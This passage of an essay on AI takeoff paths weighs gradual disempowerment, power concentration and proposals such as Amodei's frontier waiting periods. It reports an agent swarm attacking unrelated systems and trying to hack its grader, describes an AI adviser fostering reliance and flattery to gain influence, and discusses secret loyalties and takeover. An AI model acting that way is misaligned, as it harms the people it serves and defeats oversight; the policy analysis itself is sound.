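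*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People often delegate decisions, to pilots and central bankers for instance, but can still change the rules or withdraw the authority. Falling wages or widespread use of AI in government would therefore not meet this definition by themselves, because voters, courts or owners might still be able to reverse the arrangement if they wanted to.

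*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines how this ability might erode for a single person. It formalises the feedback loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe, using a model in which one person takes advice from an AI system. The advice can increase the system's future influence, so a system that optimises for something other than the person's power can gain by encouraging the person to rely on it. Flattery by current chatbots is an observable form of the same incentive. The model shows that the loop doesn't require hostile intent, but a model of one adviser and one person can't establish that a whole society would lose control.

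### When the danger belongs to the other path

A fast explosion can also lead to gradual disempowerment, although people usually link that danger with the broad path and link the research-led path with a sudden seizure of power. Suppose that a laboratory automates its research, reaches superhuman AI within a year and succeeds in aligning it. No coup follows, and the company sells access to the AI. Businesses, courts and ministries then hand over their work one decision at a time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats this as the baseline if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. The competitive pressure would be stronger than on the broad path, because the AI would already surpass people at almost everything when firms began to adopt it, and decades of adjustment might shrink to years.

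Broad automation can also concentrate power. In the example with tripled output, workers earn 60, but would have earned 180 had they kept their 60% share. The difference of 120 is more than the whole economy produced before. If a handful of companies own the chips that AI workers run on, most of that money could go to them. If many suppliers competed, they would have to pass the savings on to customers. How concentrated the gains are therefore depends on who owns the chips and how hard they compete, which takeoff speed does not determine.

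In her interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar also described the politics of such a world. Elections continue, and the candidate who promises the most material benefits wins. Voters don't mind, because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people read and believe. Her article *Extreme power concentration*, also for 80,000 Hours, traces the danger to both paths, because automation lowers the value of human labour everywhere and runaway AI progress might give one developer a huge lead.

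The two dangers can also follow one another. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people slowly lose their connection to the state while it automates much of the military, and that a coup or some other fast seizure of power follows. The early stages would be visible for years, but the last step could surprise everyone.

The path is therefore more useful for predicting how much warning there will be than for predicting who ends up with power. The entries below are rough judgements for the case where the AI systems themselves do not seize control.

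| Path | Warning time | Who holds power | Human levers that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-led, with a software explosion | Months | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, perhaps one company | Refusal by laboratory staff, government control over data centres |
| Research-led, then gradual disempowerment | Months before the explosion, years after it | AI owners at first, later perhaps nobody | Laws and ownership rules; strikes soon lose their force |
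| Broad automation with many owners | Years or decades | Many companies and states | Votes, strikes, taxes and consumer choice, all weaker as AI replaces workers |
| Broad automation with few chip owners | Years | A few owners, even if elections continue | Votes, taxes and competition law, as long as the owners do not control politics |

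## Choosing safeguards when the path is uncertain

Laws take years to pass, so governments must start work on many safeguards before anyone knows which path AI will take. They get conflicting advice, partly because forecasts differ and partly because advisers disagree about whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm.

### From a gradual transition to full automation

Erdil and Barnett's advice follows from the order in which they expect AI to take over jobs, with much ordinary work going before research. In their Epoch AI essay, they conclude that several waves of job loss will have profoundly changed public opinion by the time AI transforms growth or medicine. They advise people to plan and invest for a transition that lasts several years or even decades. They also think that AI's ability to do ordinary work deserves closer tracking than its research skills. (Epoch AI's newsletter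 gives its authors' views, not the institute's.)

If they are right that broad automation will come first, governments can expect growing public support for regulation while there is still time to use it. If a laboratory automates AI research first, that support may come too late, and people who followed their advice on what to track will have watched the wrong abilities.

Erdil and Barnett then helped to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their advice became much bolder. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that full automation is inevitable. Inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, separately discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, as the US nearly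 did with nuclear power. But Barnett and colleagues think efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages, and they cite the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that merely helps them, so they think people can only choose whether to hasten full automation or leave it to others.

Nuclear weapons are an awkward example, since only nine countries have them and many more could build them. Barnett and colleagues also concede that barriers can delay a technology, and most people who propose slowing AI want only delay. Their case against delay therefore depends on a separate claim, that full automation would do so much good that it should come as soon as possible. They expect it to bring cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people alive today. The only harm they weigh against this is the loss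 of human jobs. The essay doesn't discuss misaligned AI or concentration of power, so it gives no reason to think that a year spent making AI safer would do more harm than good.

Seven weeks later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu responded to critics who had told them their work would destroy the world. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) treats Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to a standard statement of the critics' case, and argues that the book lacks the evidence to support the claim in its title. Even if that criticism is fair, it doesn't address the worry about gradual disempowerment, which doesn't depend on any AI wanting to harm people.

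In a direct reply to Mechanize, Kulveit accepts that humanity is not very coordinated today, but thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. Drago likewise argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. Erdil and Barnett's own forecast also gives reason to doubt that full automation is inevitable. If waves of job loss turn the public against AI, voters may restrict it before full automation arrives, unless competition between states overrides them.

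Mechanize stands to profit from faster automation. It works with leading AI laboratories and has backing from Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and Google's Jeff Dean, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*. The essay on inevitability ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

### Preparing before the evidence is clear

Forethought's researchers start from roughly even odds that software progress would accelerate once AI does the research. Such a software explosion might last only months, too short a time to design safeguards, test them and pass them into law. They therefore advise watching for early signs of one, having safeguards in place before AI research is automated, and guarding against seizures of power.

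This advice depends more on the short warning time than on the odds of an explosion. Even if the chance were one in ten, preparing would make sense, because measurements and audits are a small burden compared with the damage they might prevent. Many of the precautions against coups are also ordinary good practice. Outside auditors can search a model for secret loyalties. An army can buy its AI from several suppliers, and a company can require several people to approve any use of its most capable unreleased system.

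Kulveit and colleagues expect that as AI replaces people, institutions will serve them less well, even if the AI is well aligned. They therefore propose that societies measure and protect human influence. For instance, a government could track labour's share of income or count how many of its decisions human officials still make.

Kulveit and colleagues' advice depends on the claim that votes and property lose their power once nobody needs the voters or the owners, which Davidson disputes. Their advice is also the least complete, since they say nobody has a concrete plan that would suffice. A country that reserved work for people while others did not might fall behind its rivals. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Forethought sells AI.

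### Proposals from inside the AI companies

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,386 of them have signed. They warned that AI progress might soon exceed people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

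Amodei asked for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to its growing ability to build the next generation. Two years earlier, he had played down the effect of AI that improves AI. His second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

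He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they used an extra year or two to study and align these models.

The other leading companies backed him within hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported. On 30 November Amodei followed with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, quotes and assesses the main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026):

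- Companies must assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations must test the models.
- Independent evaluators must get roughly the same access inside the company as employees.
- The government can block training, internal use or release if a model poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
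- Companies must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a significantly more capable model may help to improve future models.

Amodei wants this to be a minimum. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval that Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Anthropic also announced steps of its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and may extend the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

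On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Altman and Brockman's main premise, unlike Amodei's, is that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people can't understand it, and that a slower pace would only postpone this problem. Their concern is therefore closer to that of Kulveit and colleagues.

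Hassabis has been less specific. He endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments on the balance.

### How much time the proposals would buy

Amodei says an extra year or two would make a large difference. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested his waiting period in the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The 60-day wait would therefore provide between a sixth and a third of the extra time Amodei describes.

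The delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But the delay is longer than the wait itself, perhaps partly because a fixed wait holds research back more as progress speeds up. A 60-day wait keeps a laboratory's AI researchers one generation behind if it trains a better model every 60 days, but two generations behind if it trains one every 30 days.

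Lifland's own estimates are similar, but they come from the same model, so they don't independently confirm the result. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout takeoff, the delays would be two and four weeks, respectively. These are all medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

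Anthropic's training delay appears to achieve even less. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Both men could be right, since a company can lose a lot of business from a delay that barely slows its research. Anthropic also said it wanted the time to improve security and safety, a benefit that Lifland's estimate doesn't include.

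Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter, so he wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, the US would resume, but only as fast as it must to stay ahead. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's larger goal of delaying superintelligence until 2040. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely.

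The two therefore agree that research-led progress is dangerous but disagree about how long alignment will take. Häggström (2026) sides with Lifland in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's 14 days to slowing to 85 km/h.

### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of testing and paperwork, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't. He had told CBS News in September that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". Sacks comes from venture capital, which finances the kind of start-up he wants to protect.

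The strength of his objection depends on the law's wording. The waiting period covers only frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so a firm that adapts a small model for hospitals would not have to wait. But a loosely worded testing requirement could apply to that firm. Exempting small models would have a drawback because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates also worry about ones that anyone can download and modify.

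The laboratories do have a lot at stake. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei published his outline. Investors want new models, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) cites the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 Amodei recommends as a sign of that pressure. A speed limit for everyone would hurt Anthropic much less than slowing down alone, and might help it keep its lead. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. OpenAI and Google would benefit from shared limits for the same reason, as would the employees who signed the letter, to the extent that they own shares.

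Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself. That doubt supports binding law, which Amodei also wants. So far the companies have signed only a voluntary accord, at the White House on 29 September. By the start of December, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

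### What each measure does on each path

| Measure | Research-led jump within months | Broad automation over years |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting periods or a pause on AI-run research | Buy weeks or months, and more if countries agree on a long pause | Do little about job losses |
| Government power to block training or release | Can stop a dangerous model if evaluators notice the danger in time | Slows new capabilities but leaves existing automation in place |
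| Measuring acceleration inside laboratories | Gives the earliest warning | Shows how much time there is for slower laws |
| Limits on any one group's control | Make a coup harder | Stop a few owners of AI from dominating politics |
| Taxes on AI profits, wider ownership | Come too late unless already law | Replace some of the income that workers lose |
| Protection for voting rights and human decisions | Comes too late unless already law | Preserves influence while people still have bargaining power |

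A pause on AI-run research does little for workers because companies can keep installing the models they already have. Erdil and Barnett also expect future progress to come mainly from more computing power. If they are right, new models would keep arriving during the pause.

Taxes and ownership rules have the opposite weakness, but a legislature can partly overcome it by passing them early and delaying their effect. Suppose a country's workers now receive 60% of national income. The legislature could pass a tax on AI profits that starts automatically if that share falls below 50%, and give the revenue to citizens. The tax would cost nothing if the share never fell that far. It would still require a state able to collect it, so it would not help after a coup.

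Measurement and limits on control are useful on both paths, so they are the safest place to start. They also support the other measures. A government can't sensibly block a training run if it doesn't know what the model can do, and it can't tax a company that has become more powerful than the state.

### An example: fast research, flat GDP

Suppose a regulator learns that one lab's models are improving twice as fast as they were a year ago, while GDP has barely moved. METR's findings at Anthropic make this scenario close to real.

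Erdil and Barnett would not expect GDP to have moved yet. They would ask whether the laboratory had also doubled its computing power for experiments. If it had, the speed-up would fit their view, and the regulator should concentrate on which jobs the new models can do and on support for people who lose them. If computing power had stayed flat, the speed-up would count against their claim that computing power is the bottleneck, though a one-off improvement in method could also explain it. Going by its later essays, Mechanize would advise the regulator not to slow the laboratory down in either case.

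Forethought argues that a software explosion might not show up in GDP, so flat GDP should not reassure the regulator. The regulator should find out whether AI progress is still speeding up on the same chips. Faster progress leaves less time to find faults, so the regulator should send in evaluators before it has the answer. It should also check who can use the unreleased models and whether anyone can do so alone.

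Amodei's proposal would add a 60-to-90-day wait before the newest model could work on its successor. Lifland would go further and halt the research while governments negotiated. Sacks would leave safety to the developer, but his argument about fixed costs hardly applies to inspecting a single large laboratory.

Kulveit and colleagues would add that GDP is a poor measure of human influence, so the regulator should look at labour's share of income and at who makes decisions inside companies and ministries. Faster research also lets AI replace more workers sooner, leaving less time to pass laws while those workers still have bargaining power.

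A regulator that doesn't know which view is right can still take steps that are easy to reverse. It can demand the laboratory's figures on computing power and on the share of research that AI does, require joint approval for any use of the strongest models, and impose a 60-day wait. Mechanize's worry about delayed cures is a weak objection to the wait, which covers only research on AI capabilities. Biologists could keep using every model already on sale.

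After three months the regulator should measure the pace of progress again. Suppose computing power has not grown. If the pace has risen from double the old rate to triple, the loop may be sustaining itself, and the regulator should block the next large training run until evaluators understand the current model. If the pace is still double, the gain was probably a single jump, and the ordinary wait can continue. If the pace has fallen back, the regulator can lift the wait. The legislature should start on tax and ownership laws whatever the second measurement shows, because they will take years and may be needed on the broad path even if the laboratory slows down.

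In the US, the regulator could currently only request most of this, because no federal law lets it impose a waiting period or block a training run.
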